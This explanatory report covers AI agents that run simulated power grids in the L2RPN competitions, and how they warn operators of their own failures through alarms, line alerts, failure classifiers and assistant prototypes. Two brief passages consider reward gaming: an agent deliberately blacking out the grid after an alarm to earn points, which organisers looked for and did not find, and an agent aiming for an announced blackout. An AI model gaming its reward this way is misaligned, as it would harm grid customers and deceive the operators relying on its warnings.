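| 20 or 50 minutes | 40 | 64 |
| 15 or 55 minutes | 20 | 36 |
| 10 or 60 minutes | 0 | −200 |

The last row follows from how the code scores alarms at the edges of the window. An alarm there gets a timing score of zero, and the code then treats it as if the agent had never raised it. With five-minute steps, the useful window therefore ran from 15 to 55 minutes, although Marot and colleagues describe it as 10 to 60.

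In one February week, the two best agents both raised an alarm at step 20, but their alarm scores differed by 224 points because the grid stayed up five minutes longer under one of them. Under the winner, xd_silly, the grid collapsed at step 22, 10 minutes after the alarm, and the agent lost 200 points. Under the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, it collapsed at step 23, 15 minutes after the alarm, and the agent earned 24 points.

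Agents scored 100 for every week they completed, however many alarms they had raised, because the organisers wanted avoiding failure to remain the best strategy. The total score was

$$0.7\times\text{operation score}+0.3\times\text{alarm score}.$$

The alarm score mattered more than one would expect from its weight. In a failed week, a perfect alarm scored 300 points more than no alarm, which raised the week's total by 90 points.

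In principle, an agent in trouble could have raised an alarm and then blacked out the grid on purpose 35 minutes later. Marot and colleagues looked for this behaviour in the failed weeks of the two best agents and found none.

### An alarm that nobody answered

An alarm had no effect on the simulated grid. Even if an agent warned of a failure in the right region exactly 35 minutes ahead, no one responded and the blackout still followed. The competition therefore measured whether an agent could predict its own failure, but not whether an operator could have done anything about it.

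Marot and colleagues present the alarms as preparation for later work, in which an operator who knows the region could step in and change what happens there. They also wanted the budget to fit the usual mathematical framework of reinforcement learning, in which the current state contains everything that matters for the next decision. The budget meets this condition because it falls and recovers by a fixed rule, which a person's attention does not, and an agent can practise with it through years of simulated time. They probably also had a practical reason for not using real operators, although they do not mention it. No operator could sit through 24 simulated weeks for every submission, and different operators would have reacted differently, making the scores hard to compare. Marot names reproducible benchmarks as a benefit of these competitions.

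This choice leaves the most important numbers untested. Thirty-five minutes might be plenty for an experienced operator who knows the region, but far too little for one who must first understand why the agent has split four substations. Marot and colleagues note that later competitions could adjust the figure, but finding the right value would require studies with people.

Alarms would also be harder to score in a real control room. An operator who responds well to an alarm prevents the blackout, so the alarm looks unnecessary afterwards. In the simulator, a blackout always happened when the agent failed, so the organisers had a clear outcome to score against each time.

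### What the agents achieved

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, an earlier version of the organisers' paper, list the five best teams:

| Team | Total score | Operation score | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| xd_silly | 57.45 | 59.80 | 51.94 |
| SupremaciaChina | 47.63 | 54.69 | 31.17 |
| maze-rl | 46.81 | 54.18 | 29.61 |
| IndigoSix | 33.75 | 45.57 | 6.17 |
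| lujixiang | 27.90 | 42.21 | −5.50 |

The organisers concluded that the scoring gave teams enough reason to work on their alarms, and the result of the winner, xd_silly, supports this. The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. An agent that did so without raising any alarms would have had an alarm score of zero, because the penalties for the eight failures would have cancelled out the 1,600 points for the completed weeks. With its operation score alone, xd_silly would have had about 42 points in total and finished third.

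But the alarm score also depends heavily on how well an agent runs the grid, because every completed week earns the full 100 points. The five teams rank in the same order on operation and alarms. A high alarm score alone therefore does not show that an agent is good at warning.

The failed weeks give a better idea of how well the agents' alarms worked. The two leading agents each failed in eight weeks, seven of which were the same. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its failures, and the runner-up before four.

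| | xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Average attention budget | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Share of time with a budget below 1 | 1.5% | 10% |
| Average grid actions per week | 23.5 | 26.5 |
| Most grid actions in a week | 38 | 64 |

With only eight failures each, the difference between five and four means little. The week-by-week scores average about 55 for the winner and 41 for the runner-up, somewhat above the alarm scores on the leaderboard. Marot and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the detailed results may come from a separate run.

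In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the agent raised an alarm only 10 minutes ahead, too late to be valid. Marot and colleagues observe that this often happened right after an attack on an important high-voltage line. An overloaded line disconnects after about 15 minutes, so an agent that waits for the overload before warning will usually be too late if it cannot fix the problem. To warn in time, it would have had to recognise before the attack that the grid could not survive it. The attacks were randomly timed, so some of these penalties were for failing to predict an event that the agent had no way to foresee.

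The agents did even worse at naming the region. Only one of the nine valid alarms, by xd_silly in a June week, earned full marks for it. Under the alarm code, a region is right if it contains a line that protection equipment disconnected at the start of the cascade. An alarm that names several regions gets no extra credit, even if one of them is right. The other eight alarms therefore named either the wrong region or more than one. An agent picking one of the three regions at random would be right about three times in nine on average. In a control room, an alarm for the wrong region could lead the operator to spend half of the available 35 minutes studying the wrong part of the grid.

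False alarms carried no penalty except that each used up some of the attention budget. xd_silly ran the grid for about 132 simulated days, including the failed weeks, so at 0.63 alarms a day it must have raised roughly 80. A blackout followed within the useful window on five occasions. For SupremaciaChina, the same calculation gives a little over 100 alarms and four occasions. Many of the other alarms may have pointed to real dangers that the agent then overcame by itself, but to an operator they would have looked much like false alarms. Less than one alarm a day is not much work for a control room, but an operator who has seen fifteen alarms without a blackout following may not hurry to study the next one.

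Marot and colleagues assessed both agents by their own theory of trust and concluded that neither was trustworthy enough yet. The agents had good reliability but little credibility, because they were not selective enough about the time and region of their alarms. They also had limited intimacy, because they took too little account of the attention budget.

### How the two best agents decided when to warn

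Both agents started from the switching actions that the 2020 competition's winner had learned, but used them differently. RTE's list of published agents, *External Contributions* in L2RPN Baselines, links to the code of both.

The winner, xd_silly, used a neural network to quickly estimate how each action would change the spare capacity on the lines. With these estimates, the agent searched for the best combination of up to four successive actions, then tested the most promising sequences in the simulator. It raised an alarm only if none of them was likely to relieve the overload, and a rule kept it from repeating the alarm within three steps. To an operator, an alarm therefore meant that there was an overload the agent had found no way to clear.

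The plan covered only four steps, or 20 minutes, and the agent assumed that nothing unexpected would happen in that time.

SupremaciaChina simulated each action on a prepared list and took the best one, without planning later actions. It used rules and a learned model to decide when to raise alarms. The rules checked for overloads and lines out of service, and required at least five steps between alarms. The model estimated how appropriate an alarm would be at that moment, as a percentage, and could trigger one if the estimate was above 70%. In tests on separate data, adding the model to the rules improved the alarm score by a few points.

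The rules reacted to almost any overload, including those that the agent was about to clear. This explains why SupremaciaChina ran short of budget more often, even though it raised only about half of the 1.5 alarms a day that the budget allows on average. Problems on a grid come in clusters, so an agent can use three alarms in one afternoon and have none left for the evening.

This happened in one of the January weeks. SupremaciaChina raised two alarms early in the week, while xd_silly raised one. Later, when the grid was in difficulty again, SupremaciaChina raised its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was 15 minutes too early to count, and had no budget left for another. It made a long series of switching actions that took the grid far from its original topology, and Marot and colleagues write that it did not seem to know "what it was actually doing". An operator taking over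 at that point would have had to make sense of all these changes more than an hour after the last warning.

In the same situation, xd_silly kept the grid running with four actions. It failed 95 minutes before the end of the week, but by then it had enough budget to raise an alarm 20 minutes before the blackout. It scored 42.7 points, and its rival scored −200.

In two other weeks, the leading agents raised their last alarms close to the ideal 35 minutes, but only because they then ran out of budget. Marot and colleagues think the agents would probably have raised another alarm if they could, and call the timing partly lucky.

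### Why a passive agent's failures are easier to predict

Both leading agents relied mainly on rules for their alarms, so the organisers wanted to know how well simple rules could predict failures. They wrote two sets of rules and tested each with two agents. One agent did nothing, and the other simulated many possible actions and took the best, much like SupremaciaChina. Neither completed any of the 24 test scenarios, so there were 24 failures to predict with each agent.

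The first set of rules raised an alarm whenever a line was out of service and another line was overloaded, and named the regions with the overloads. The second set also ran a limited N-1 check, simulating the loss of each of the ten lines that the opponent could attack. It warned about the regions concerned if a loss would push the loading of any line above a chosen threshold and there had been no alarm for a while.

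| Failures with a successful alarm | Agent that does nothing | Agent that simulates and acts |
|---|---|---|
| First set of rules | 14 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| Second set, with simulated line losses | 21 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

The second set of rules could predict most of the passive agent's failures but only about half of the active agent's. With the passive agent, the rules only have to predict what the grid will do. If one line is out, another is overloaded and nobody intervenes, a blackout is almost certain. The first serious overload usually leads to a blackout, so the agent still has plenty of its attention budget left to raise an alarm.

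With the active agent, the rules would also have to predict what the agent will do. Suppose three overloads occur in a week. The passive agent fails at the first, and the rules correctly raise an alarm. The active agent clears the first two, so alarms for those use up the budget needlessly, and there may be none left for a warning when the third comes.

The active agent's remaining failures are also harder to recognise. Because it clears the simple overloads, it fails only in complicated cases, such as a sudden collapse after an attack or trouble that builds up through several of its own actions. These failures give little warning, so a rule that looks for an overload and a missing line is less likely to catch them. Better agents will therefore tend to be harder to supervise with rules of this kind.

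The share of predicted failures can be a misleading measure of trustworthiness. A do-nothing agent that gave 21 perfect alarms in 24 failed weeks would have an alarm score of 62.5, above the competition winner's 51.94, even though the grid blacked out every week. The organisers avoided rewarding this by giving grid operation 70% of the total score.

Marot and colleagues conclude that rules are not enough for a complex agent and that a learned alarm model could do better. Their experiment gives more support to the conclusion about rules, since it did not test a learned model. The only evidence for a learned model comes from SupremaciaChina, whose model added a few points. The winner's approach seems at least as promising. Its alarms depended on whether the agent could find a solution, and that information is not available to a separate set of rules applied to the grid from outside the agent.

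Even that approach cannot predict when lightning or an opponent will take out a line, but an agent can work out in advance whether it could cope with losing a particular one. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* describes the design of the 2022 competition, which had no alarm score and ranked agents only by the costs of energy losses, operation and blackouts. When the organisers brought warnings back in 2023, they asked for alerts about the loss of single lines.

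## The 2023 competition: alerts about single lines, and later failure predictors

In May 2023, RTE and the Île-de-France region, which includes Paris, launched a competition with a grand prize of up to €500,000 (Jumelages-Partenariats, *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"*, 2023). The main part, the Assistant Track, again scored agents on the warnings they gave while running a simulated grid by themselves. In slides from that June, Lefieux (2023) presented the challenge as part of work on a real-time assistant that would recommend remedial actions operators can trust.

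In 2021, an agent had to warn when it was about to fail somewhere in a region. In 2023, it had to issue warnings about single lines, which the organisers called alerts. An alert meant that if the line were lost, the agent might not keep the grid running for the next hour.

### What an alert predicts

An agent's alert about a line is right if the opponent attacks that line and a blackout follows within the hour. The alert is unnecessary if the grid survives the hour after the attack, and it does not count if the opponent never attacks the line.

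This makes the scores depend much less on luck than in 2021, when agents lost points for blackouts that followed attacks they could not predict. To raise a correct alert, an agent only has to predict what would happen after an attack, not when the attack will come.

Operators already think in these terms when they check N-1 security. An agent that raises no alerts is in effect predicting that the grid can withstand the loss of any one line the opponent can attack, at least for an hour and with the help of quick corrective actions. This matches the looser version of the N-1 rule, which allows such actions. But an alert only means that the agent predicts that it will fail, and an operator may know a remedy that is not in the agent's list of actions.

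| | Alarm (2021) | Alert (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The agent will soon fail | The agent would fail after losing a named line |
| Location | One of three regions | A single line |
| Timing | 15 to 55 minutes before the blackout | In force when the attack begins |
| Cost of an unnecessary warning | One unit of the attention budget | Points, but only if an attack on the line follows |
| Weight in the total score | 30% | 25% |

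According to RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* (2023), an alert counts only if it is part of the action that the agent chose just before the attack. The agent gets full credit for an alert it first raised five minutes before the attack, but none for one it raised an hour before and has since dropped. The agent therefore renews its list of alerts at every step, and the score does not depend on how long a line has been on the list.

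With an hour's notice, an operator could rejoin a split substation or have a power station start up, so that the grid could withstand losing the line. With five minutes, the operator would barely have time to read the alert and find the line on the map.

The alert reward also has no attention budget, so an agent could keep ten lines on its list all day without any penalty for the nine that the opponent didn't attack. In a control room, an operator would have to consider all ten.

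### When an alert pays

Grid2Op's reward for alerts has four main values:

| After an attack on a line | The agent had raised an alert | The agent had not |
|---|---|---|
| The grid survives for an hour | −1 | +1 |
| The grid blacks out within the hour | +2 | −10 |

An agent also gets 1 point for completing the week. If the opponent attacks several lines, the code averages their scores. For example, if a blackout follows attacks on two lines and the agent raised an alert for only one of them, it scores −4.

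From these values one can calculate when an agent should raise an alert. Let *p* be the probability that a blackout follows within an hour of an attack on the line. The expected rewards are

$$\text{with an alert: } 2p-(1-p)=3p-1,\qquad \text{without: } -10p+(1-p)=1-11p.$$

The alert is the better choice if 3*p* − 1 > 1 − 11*p*, which means *p* > 1/7, or about 14%. The probability of an attack doesn't affect the choice, because both options earn nothing if no attack comes. An unnecessary alert scores 2 points less than staying silent, and a missed blackout scores 12 points less than a correct alert, so RTE treated a missed blackout as six times as bad as an unnecessary alert.

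| Probability of a blackout after the attack | Expected reward with an alert | Expected reward without |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | −0.85 | 0.45 |
| 14.3% (1/7) | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| 33.3% (1/3) | 0.00 | −2.67 |
| 100% | 2.00 | −10.00 |

Between 1/11 and 1/3, the agent can expect to lose points whichever it chooses, so good prediction is not enough when the outcome is uncertain. The agent does better if it changes the grid beforehand so that the grid can clearly cope with losing the line.

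An agent earns 2 points for a blackout it announced with an alert and only 1 for surviving an attack. Aiming for such a blackout is still a poor strategy, except perhaps near the end of the week, because a blackout ends the week early and the agent loses the rewards for all later attacks, the point for completing the week and much of its operation score.

The 1/7 threshold holds for the reward that teams could use to train their agents. The competition score may have used other values, so the threshold for the ranking could differ, although the incentive probably had the same direction. In 2021 the organisers had changed some of the default penalties. The scoring script (RTE, 2023) takes the assistant score from a separate component, multiplies it by 100 and cuts off anything below −300. It reads a single number at the end of each week, whereas the training reward is given after every attack,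 so the component must at least combine a week's attacks in some way.

A threshold of this kind does not limit how many alerts an operator receives. A blackout can cost many millions of euros and reading an alert takes a few minutes, so a TSO that compared only these two things would want an alert for almost any risk, and the operator would soon stop reading them. The 2021 attention budget used arbitrary numbers, but it did represent this problem.

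### How an agent can find the dangerous lines

RTE (2023) published an example agent with the Grid2Op platform that uses a simple method to raise alerts. At every step, the agent simulates the loss of each line that can have an alert, together with the action it is about to take. It counts the resulting overloads and records the highest loading. If the simulation fails, it counts every line as overloaded. It then ranks the lines, first by the number of overloads and then by the highest loading, and raises alerts for the worst 30%, except those whose loss would leave all loadings below 0.99.

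On a grid with 20 such lines, this gives at most six alerts. If eight of them are dangerous, two go without an alert.

The method also looks only one step, or five minutes, ahead. Like ordinary N-1 analysis, it finds the lines whose loss would cause an overload, but it does not check whether the agent could clear that overload. A strong agent using this method would raise alerts for many losses that it could easily handle. For an agent that does little more than reconnect lines, as the example does by default, the losses that cause an overload are nearly the same as the losses it cannot handle.

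A better method would simulate the loss of a line and then let the agent search for a remedy in the simulated grid, raising an alert only if the search fails. The 2021 winner decided when to raise alarms in a similar way, but only for overloads that had already occurred. Doing this in advance for every line takes far more computing. With 20 lines and 200 possible remedies for each, the agent would need up to 4,000 simulations at every step. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* reports that a later version of a 2023 entry needed about 70 simulations per step on average to run the grid. A team could reduce the work by checking only the lines whose loss causes an overload and by trying the most promising remedies first.

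### How alerts decided first place

The competition grid had 118 substations, 186 lines, 62 generators and 99 loads, plus batteries. According to *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by Artelys, the optimisation company that topped the ranking, the grid's energy mix followed the one planned for France in 2035, with 30% renewables. Teams had 832 simulated weeks to train on. The organisers divided the grid into three zones and let an agent act in each zone at every step, so it could now combine up to three of the roughly 75,000 available substation actions.

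The total score gave operation a weight of 0.6, alerts 0.25 and the use of renewables 0.15. The weights come from RTE's script, and they reproduce the totals that Artelys published for the three best teams:

| Team | Total | Operation | Renewables | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

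The runner-up gained 0.25 points on Artelys by running the grid slightly better and 1.95 by curtailing much less wind and solar power. Artelys gained 3.04 points on the runner-up with its alerts, and so won by 0.85. If the organisers had left out the alerts and kept the other two weights in proportion, the runner-up would have won by 69.2 to 66.2. For Artelys to come first, alerts had to count for at least 19% of the score.

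The 2023 results are a better measure of how well agents warn than the 2021 results, because the two leading agents had nearly equal operation scores but were 12 points apart on alerts.

Artelys points out that the assistant score still depended on how well an agent ran the grid, because a perfect agent would never need to raise an alert and a poor one would need to raise many. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* gives an example from 208 simulated weeks. When the later version let each zone act independently, it completed 135 weeks and had an assistant score of 35.1. When the zones acted in sequence, it completed 150 weeks and had an assistant score of 44.6. The assistant score rose by 9.5 points, while the operation score rose by less than 3.

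The sequential version failed in 58 weeks and kept the grid running for an average of 5.9 days per week. If the opponent attacked about once a day, as in 2021, the agent faced roughly 1,200 attacks, and fewer than 5% of them led to a blackout even if every failure came within an hour of an attack. With the training values, an agent like this would average about 0.48 points per attack if it never raised an alert, almost half the 1.05 it would earn by predicting every outcome correctly. It would average −0.86 if it always raised alerts for every line.

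Artelys built its agent from several specialised parts. When the grid needs an intervention, a neural network proposes topological actions. To train the network, Artelys simulated many actions and kept the ones that most consistently helped. It then recorded which of these worked best in many situations, trained the network to imitate those choices, and improved it with reinforcement learning. If no topological action is good enough, an optimiser calculates the redispatch and curtailment that would relieve the lines while keeping financial cost and carbon emissions as low as possible. It does this first for the current topology and then, if necessary, for the best ones the network has proposed. Like earlier agents, the Artelys agent simulates actions before taking them and returns the grid to its original state when conditions allow.

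The white paper does not explain how this agent decided when to raise alerts, so other teams can learn little about raising them from the best result in the Assistant Track. The agent's structure would suit simulating the loss of a line and then searching for remedies, since the optimiser can detect when no redispatch within the limits would be enough. Artelys also knew the simulation software well because it had helped RTE develop it.

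It is less clear who won the prize. *Using Reinforcement and Optimization for grid operation* (2024), the abstract of a talk by Artelys staff, describes the agent as first on the private leaderboard, which used test weeks that the teams had not seen. But in *The Evolution of Grid Operations*, Dang refers to a "victory" in the challenge by his team at the AI company La Javaness. That team's scores match those of the third team in the table. The prize may have depended on more than the score. La Javaness has since worked on turning its entry into an assistant that recommends three topological actions, which the operator can accept, change or discard.

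Another part of the challenge, the Sim2Real Track, moved agents from the simple simulator they had trained on to a more realistic one. The Artelys agent's score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after some retraining. The track did not score alerts, so it did not test whether an agent that warns reliably in one simulator still does so in another. A TSO would need to know this before relying on alerts from an agent trained on simulated data.

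No operator took part in the Assistant Track, and as in 2021, nothing happened in response to a warning. The organisers assumed that an agent should survive for an hour after losing a line because operators need time to respond. Artelys says the interface between operator and machine is probably the most crucial remaining challenge before operators can use such agents.

Two other contests used L2RPN grids but did not score warnings. One, at TU Delft in 2023, drew 12 teams and 410 submissions. It used the 2022 environment, which did not support the alert reward. The other, described in IRT SystemX's *PowerGrid Dataset*, reused the Assistant Track's grid and sought machine-learning methods that speed up power-flow simulation by several orders of magnitude. IRT SystemX reports that it attracted over 76 participants. Faster simulation would help an agent check more line losses before each decision.

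### Classifiers trained on past failures

Researchers can also leave the agent as it is and train a separate program to recognise when the agent is about to fail. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) does this for three agents on the 118-substation grid of the 2022 competition. The first agent did nothing. The second combined reinforcement learning with fixed rules and acted when a line's loading reached 0.95. The third extended the second by also looking for robust topologies once loading passed 0.85. Each agent ran 1,662 simulated weeks ten times with different random events. The passive agent failed in 99% of its runs and the two trained agents in about 70%, which gave the researchers 39,635 failures to study.

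They compared the grid five minutes before each blackout with its state at the start of the week, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the failures into five groups:

| Group | Share of the passive agent's failures | Share of the trained agents' failures | Average highest loading | Average number of changed substations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology | 10% | 60% | 1.03 | 5.5 |
| Disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 1.43 | 0.9 |
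| Lower consumption | 26% | 20% | 1.13 | 1.7 |
| Higher flows on lines | 7% | 7% | 1.24 | 3.6 |
| Higher generation | 1% | 1% | 1.25 | 2.9 |

The passive agent mostly failed when several lines were out and another was far above its limit, which any operator would recognise as an emergency. The trained agents mostly failed after changing several substations, and five minutes before the blackout the most overloaded line was on average only 3% above its limit. Such mild warning signs help explain why simple rules had done poorly with the active agent in the 2021 study.

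About one failure in ten, 4,057 in all, happened because the opponent attacked the line between substations 21 and 22. The remaining lines could not supply the customers there, and a cascade followed in fewer than three steps whatever the agent did. Lehna and colleagues consider this a design error in the environment. An alert for that line would always be correct, but it would be permanent, so an operator would learn nothing from it after the first day. The TSO would have to strengthen the grid there or arrange in advance to cut off some customers.

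To predict failures, the researchers collected 189,563 snapshots of the grid. Half came from heavily loaded moments that the grid survived. The rest came in equal numbers from 25, 15 and 5 minutes before a blackout. The inputs included line flows, how long each line had been overloaded, maintenance, generator output, consumption, the time of day and which agent was in charge. The program had to determine whether a snapshot was safe and, if not, how close it was to a blackout.

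LightGBM performed best of the five types of model. It builds a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It assigned 82% of the test snapshots to the correct class out of four. It distinguished safe snapshots from failing ones with 87% accuracy, both on the test data and on data from the competition's separate validation environment. Two neural networks reached 84% on this simpler task, where guessing would give 50%.

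Lehna and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, but their figures allow an estimate. They also give a balanced accuracy of 76%, which is the average of the shares that the model gets right in each of the four classes. Let *r* be the share of safe snapshots it recognises and *m* the average share for the other three classes. If half of the test snapshots were safe, as in the whole data set, then

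$$\frac{r+m}{2}=0.82\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{r+3m}{4}=0.76,$$

so *m* is 0.70 and *r* is 0.94. The model would then raise a false alarm for about 6% of the safe snapshots. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 9%. The accuracy of 87% on the simpler task implies that the model noticed about 80% of the snapshots that came before a blackout.

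The number of false alarms an operator would see depends on how often the program makes a prediction. If it made one at every five-minute step, a rate of 6% would give about 17 false alarms a day. But the safe snapshots came from heavily loaded moments, and quiet ones should be easier to classify. Marot (2022) notes in *AI assistant congestion management* that RTE set the line limits in its simulated grids so that congestion would occur a few per cent of the time. If the program ran only during congestion, and congestion made up 3% of all steps, the same 6% rate would give about one false alarm every two days.

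Most of the warnings could still be false. If one in a hundred heavily loaded moments came shortly before a blackout, ten out of 1,000 such moments would be dangerous. The program would flag eight of them and raise about 59 false alarms among the other 990. Only about one warning in eight would be right, even though the program is 87% accurate on a balanced test.

The predictions were weakest at the longest lead time. For snapshots taken 25 minutes before a blackout, the model gave the grid an average 38% chance of surviving. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because nothing may be wrong with the grid until an attack 10 minutes later. Marot and colleagues had considered 35 minutes the ideal warning time, so the longest lead time would also have been the most useful to an operator.

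The model also relied heavily on information that a control room already has. Of its 30 most important inputs, 16 measured how long a particular line had been overloaded. An operator who sees that a line has been over its limit for 10 minutes already knows that it may disconnect. The researchers compared their model with four other learned models, but not with a rule based on overloads like those in the 2021 study, so it is hard to tell how much machine learning added. They suggest that an agent could use such predictions, instead of a fixed loading threshold, to decide when to act. That might be more valuable than the warnings, since an agent that acted earlier could prevent some of the failures.

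### From a score to a probability an operator can use

The output of such a classifier can overstate the real probability of failure, because half of the training snapshots were failing, while failures are rare in operation. If only 1% of heavily loaded moments come before a blackout, the odds of a failure are 99 times lower than in the training data, and an output of 50% corresponds to a real probability of 1%. To reach a probability of 1/7, the break-even point of the alert reward, the output would have to be about 94%. This calculation assumes that the model's outputs were accurate for its training data, which a developer would have to check by comparing predicted with actual failure rates.

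Conformal prediction is a general statistical method for choosing a warning threshold with a known rate of misses, even if the model's outputs are not real probabilities. The developer sets aside *n* past failures that the model did not train on and records the danger score the model gives to each. To miss no more than a share *α* of future failures, the developer arranges these scores from lowest to highest, takes the one at position

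$$k=\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$$

and has the program warn whenever a new score is at least that high. With 99 past failures and a permitted miss rate of 10%, *k* is 10, so the tenth-lowest score becomes the threshold. A new failure is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order of the old ones, and the probability that its score lies below the threshold is at most 10 in 100.

This guarantee puts no limit on false alarms. With a weak model, the threshold may be so low that the program warns almost constantly. The developer can instead limit false alarms, but not misses, by applying the same method to safe moments, and needs a better model to reduce both.

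The guarantee also requires that new failures resemble the old ones. Snapshots from the same simulated week are nearly identical, so they should not count as separate cases. If the developer retrains the agent, it will fail in different ways, so the threshold needs new data. Even when the condition holds, 10% is an average over all failures. The program could catch every failure on ordinary days and miss most of those in a severe storm, when operators would need it most.

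Evidential neural networks address a different problem, namely that a single probability does not reveal how much the model knows about a situation. Instead of one probability for each outcome, the network produces an amount of evidence for it, a number *e<sub>k</sub>* that is zero or more. With *K* possible outcomes, the probability of outcome *k* and the overall uncertainty *u* are

$$p_k=\frac{e_k+1}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S},\qquad\text{where } S=\sum_{j=1}^{K}(e_j+1).$$

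If the network assigns 50 units of evidence to each of two outcomes, survival and blackout, the probability of a blackout is 50% and the uncertainty is 2/102, or about 2%. If it assigns no evidence to either, the probability is still 50%, but the uncertainty is 100%. In the first case, the model was trained on many similar situations and about half ended in a blackout, so a preventive action is probably worth its cost. In the second, the model has no basis for a prediction, and the operator should run a separate study or call a colleague who knows that part of the grid.

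However, the network learns how much evidence to output, and it can output a lot in a situation it has never seen. A developer could test for this by leaving certain events out of the training data, such as the loss of particular lines or of two lines at once, and checking whether the uncertainty rises when they occur. This would be easy on the L2RPN grids, because the opponent attacks only a fixed list of lines and every other line can serve as a test.

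## Two prototypes: ranked suggestions and plans the operator can edit

Two research prototypes help the operator find a remedy after a warning. The Vienna company enliteAI turned its winning entry in the 2022 L2RPN competition into an assistant that ranks possible actions for the operator to choose from. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University built an interface that lets the operator change part of a proposed switching plan and have the optimiser recalculate the rest.

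### How the 2022 winner finds its suggestions

*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The agent treats switching actions like moves in a game and looks several moves ahead.

The competition grid, with 118 substations, allowed 72,958 topological actions, too many to train on with the company's computers. The team kept only the 2,000 actions that most often came out best in a brute-force search, an approach much like the one Artelys took a year later. The team then trained a neural network to estimate which of these actions suit a given state of the grid.

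When a line's loading passes 98%, the agent starts a tree search. The root of the tree is the present grid, each branch is an action, and each new node is the simulated grid that follows. At every state *s*, the search tries the action *a* with the highest value of a formula whose standard form is

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that have gone through this action, and *P* is the probability the network gives it. *N*(*s*) counts the visits to the state, *N*(*s*,*a*) counts how often the search has tried the action there, and *c* is a constant. The search therefore starts with the actions the network rates most probable and turns to others if those give poor results. It stops once it has found enough different solutions, for example six that each keep the grid safe for at least ten steps (50 minutes). The autonomous agent takes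 the action that keeps the grid running longest, but an assistant can show the operator all the solutions.

Dorfer and colleagues tested several versions on 520 simulated weeks in which an opponent attacked lines. Always taking the network's top-ranked action kept the grid running for only 50.4% of the steps. Simulating the 25 top-ranked actions and taking the best raised this to 65.3%, compared with 61.1% for a one-step simulation of every available action. The full agent, which added redispatch and curtailment, reached 82.1%. It used 60% less redispatch and curtailment than a version that relied on them alone, which reached 74.5%.

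In 35% of cases, the switching action that worked best together with redispatch was not the one the neural network ranked first. That is a good reason to show operators several candidates with their simulated effects. But the candidates can never include any of the 70,958 actions that the team removed before training, even when one of them would be best.

### From a suggestion to a switched line

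Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, built the assistant around this agent and put a demonstration online that runs on a simulated grid. It works as follows:

1. A monitor continuously compares the grid with its limits and watches for events such as the loss of a line.
2. If it expects an overload, the tree search looks for actions, or short sequences of actions, that would clear it.
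3. The interface shows the operator a ranked list of the best candidates. Besides the relief each one brings, the assessment covers other safety criteria, such as whether the grid would still be N-1 secure.
4. The operator tests candidates in a power-flow simulation and confirms one.
5. The program carries out the confirmed action, and the monitor continues from the new state.

The assistant produces recommendations in less than three seconds, while the operator has between a few minutes, after an equipment failure, and several hours to remedy a problem. The operator's check is therefore the slow part, but Fuxjäger and colleagues did not time it.

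The simulated consequences are also only as reliable as the forecast behind them. In the 2022 tests, the full tree search kept the grid running for 76.9% of the steps without any redispatch, but it had access to the simulator's actual future states, which no control room has.

Fuxjäger and colleagues examined the problem by making switching plans for one forecast and then changing the wind. In two tests they raised or lowered all wind output by 10%. In two more they raised it by 25% in one half of the grid and lowered it by 25% in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing. A small share made it much worse, causing overloads the researchers call potentially disastrous. An operator who sees only a simulation of the expected weather cannot tell these actions from the safe ones, and a fragile action could easily be ranked first. The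 team was considering adding a robustness check to the assistant.

### A setting for how much to switch

The same agent can plan a day ahead, which leaves more time to compare options. For this, Fuxjäger and colleagues added a preference setting, α, which runs from 0 (redispatch only) to 1 (switching only). They split 52 simulated weeks into days, turned off the opponent and kept the 246 days with congestion.

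| α | Congestion left, compared with doing nothing | Switching, compared with α = 1 | Redispatch, compared with α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.8% | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.6% | 20.4% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.6% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

All three mixed settings left less congestion than either extreme, but equal steps on the scale have very uneven effects. Between 0.25 and 0.5, redispatch falls by 75 percentage points and switching rises by 54. From 0.5 to 0.75, redispatch falls by only 17 points and switching rises by another 28. An operator would need to see several finished plans side by side, because it is hard to tell from the number alone what will change.

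On one difficult summer day, the agent with α at 0.5 used switching operations when the first overload was expected at 8:00, then added some redispatch from about 9:30 as the problem grew. It used about 60% less redispatch than the redispatch-only plan and about 80% fewer switching operations than the switching-only plan.

Fuxjäger and colleagues expected smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators would skip switching actions that bring little benefit. They also wrote that use in a real control room was still a long way off.

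The underlying method has performed well in later research. In August 2026, *Learning to Run Power Networks* reported an independent evaluation on a grid with 14 substations. An agent based on enliteAI's original design survived 92.8% of the steps, and one with a simpler reward, based only on whether the grid stayed up, survived 98.4%. The grid was small, though, with 203 possible actions after duplicates were removed.

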